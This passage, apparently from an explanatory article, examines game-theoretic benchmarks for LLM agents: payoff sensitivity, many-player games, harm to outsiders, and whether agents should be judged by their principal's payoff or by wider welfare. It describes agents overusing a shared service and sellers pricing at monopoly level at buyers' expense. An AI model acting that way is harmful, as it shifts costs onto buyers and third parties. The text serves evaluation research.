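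The simulation assumes that users can see one another's payoffs and switch freely. The exact results depended on how strongly users favoured higher earners, but larger groups consistently had a greater risk of poor outcomes.

### What a two-by-two game leaves out

Cobben and colleagues argue that small symmetric games isolate a conflict between individual and collective interests that often also occurs in larger, less symmetric situations. They acknowledge that their benchmark omits repetition and private information. Two people who classified 30 of the scenarios agreed on 26, which suggests that readers can recognise the intended games but doesn't show that those games fit the original risks. On average, GPT-5.1 matched each strategic risk to three different games, so the correct action for a given risk can depend on which of those games the model is given.

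The answer can also depend on payoffs that GPT-5.1 invented. Suppose that in a game of chicken each player earns 3 if both swerve, and if only one swerves, that player earns 1 and the other earns 5. Both outcomes total 6. Raising the 5 to 6 gives the unequal outcome the higher total, but the worse-off player still earns 1 instead of 3. When the researchers redrew the payoffs while keeping their order, the outcome with the highest total changed in 67 percent of draws for chicken. It never changed in the other games, partly because the redraws for the prisoner's dilemma kept mutual cooperation best. No model moved more than two places in the overall ranking, so the comparison between models depends less on the exact payoffs than the individual verdicts do.

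For risks that involve many actors, they suggest reading a two-player game as a slice of a larger one, with the other players' actions held fixed. This can reverse the conclusion about welfare. If two players in the 64-player public goods game both contribute, each gives up 1 point and gets back only 0.06, so the pair does best by keeping its points. But the two-player table leaves out the other 62 players, who would together have gained almost 3.9 points from the contributions.

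The payoffs can also leave out people outside the game. In one scenario, two psychiatrists decide whether to rush patients through the consent process for a drug trial. The patients face the greatest risk, but the payoffs belong only to the psychiatrists. Claude 4.5 Opus reached mutual cooperation in nearly all the prisoner's dilemma stories, but never when it saw only the payoffs. Its high score on the stories may reflect concern for patients or the public, but the key measures that concern only when their interests coincide with the players' total payoff.

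### Which reference point to use

The case for judging an agent by its principal's payoff is that users expect loyalty. Someone who sends an agent to negotiate a price does not want it to split the difference out of kindness, and an agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit. *CoopEval* also points out that making models more generous relies on developers and users choosing generous models, whereas good rules can work even if everyone is selfish. But good rules are not always available. Willis and colleagues give the example of many assistants sharing an online service that slows down when overused. The assistants cannot identify one another or negotiate, and each serves its user best by taking more.

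Others think agents should protect people outside the interaction. The psychiatrists' patients cannot propose a contract or punish a defector, so rules that help the players cooperate may not help them. It is hard to decide which outsiders count and how much of the principal's payoff an agent may sacrifice for them. Evaluators can at least make their choice explicit by giving outsiders payoffs in the answer key, or by setting a level of harm that no gain to the principal can excuse.

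Judging agents by the players' total payoff does not solve this problem. In the two-firm logit market, moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price raises the sellers' joint profit by 0.23 per potential buyer but costs buyers 0.39. In matching pennies, the total is always zero, whether the play is good or bad. Departing from equilibrium benefits both players in a prisoner's dilemma, harms buyers in a pricing game, and merely loses money to a skilled opponent in poker.

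A third position is that evaluators should report several measures and leave the judgement to whoever deploys the agent. *CoopEval* reports three measures, on the grounds that performance in non-zero-sum games can only be measured relative to a population of other agents. Manoranjan and Gaikwad go further and question whether payoff-maximising players are the right model for simulations of public policy.

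When evaluators report several measures, a developer can advertise the most flattering one, and a regulator still has to make a single decision to approve or reject the agent. Evaluators can limit selective advertising by naming the main measure before the test. For a purchasing agent, that might be the buyer's savings against a stated mix of sellers, with harm to outsiders reported separately.
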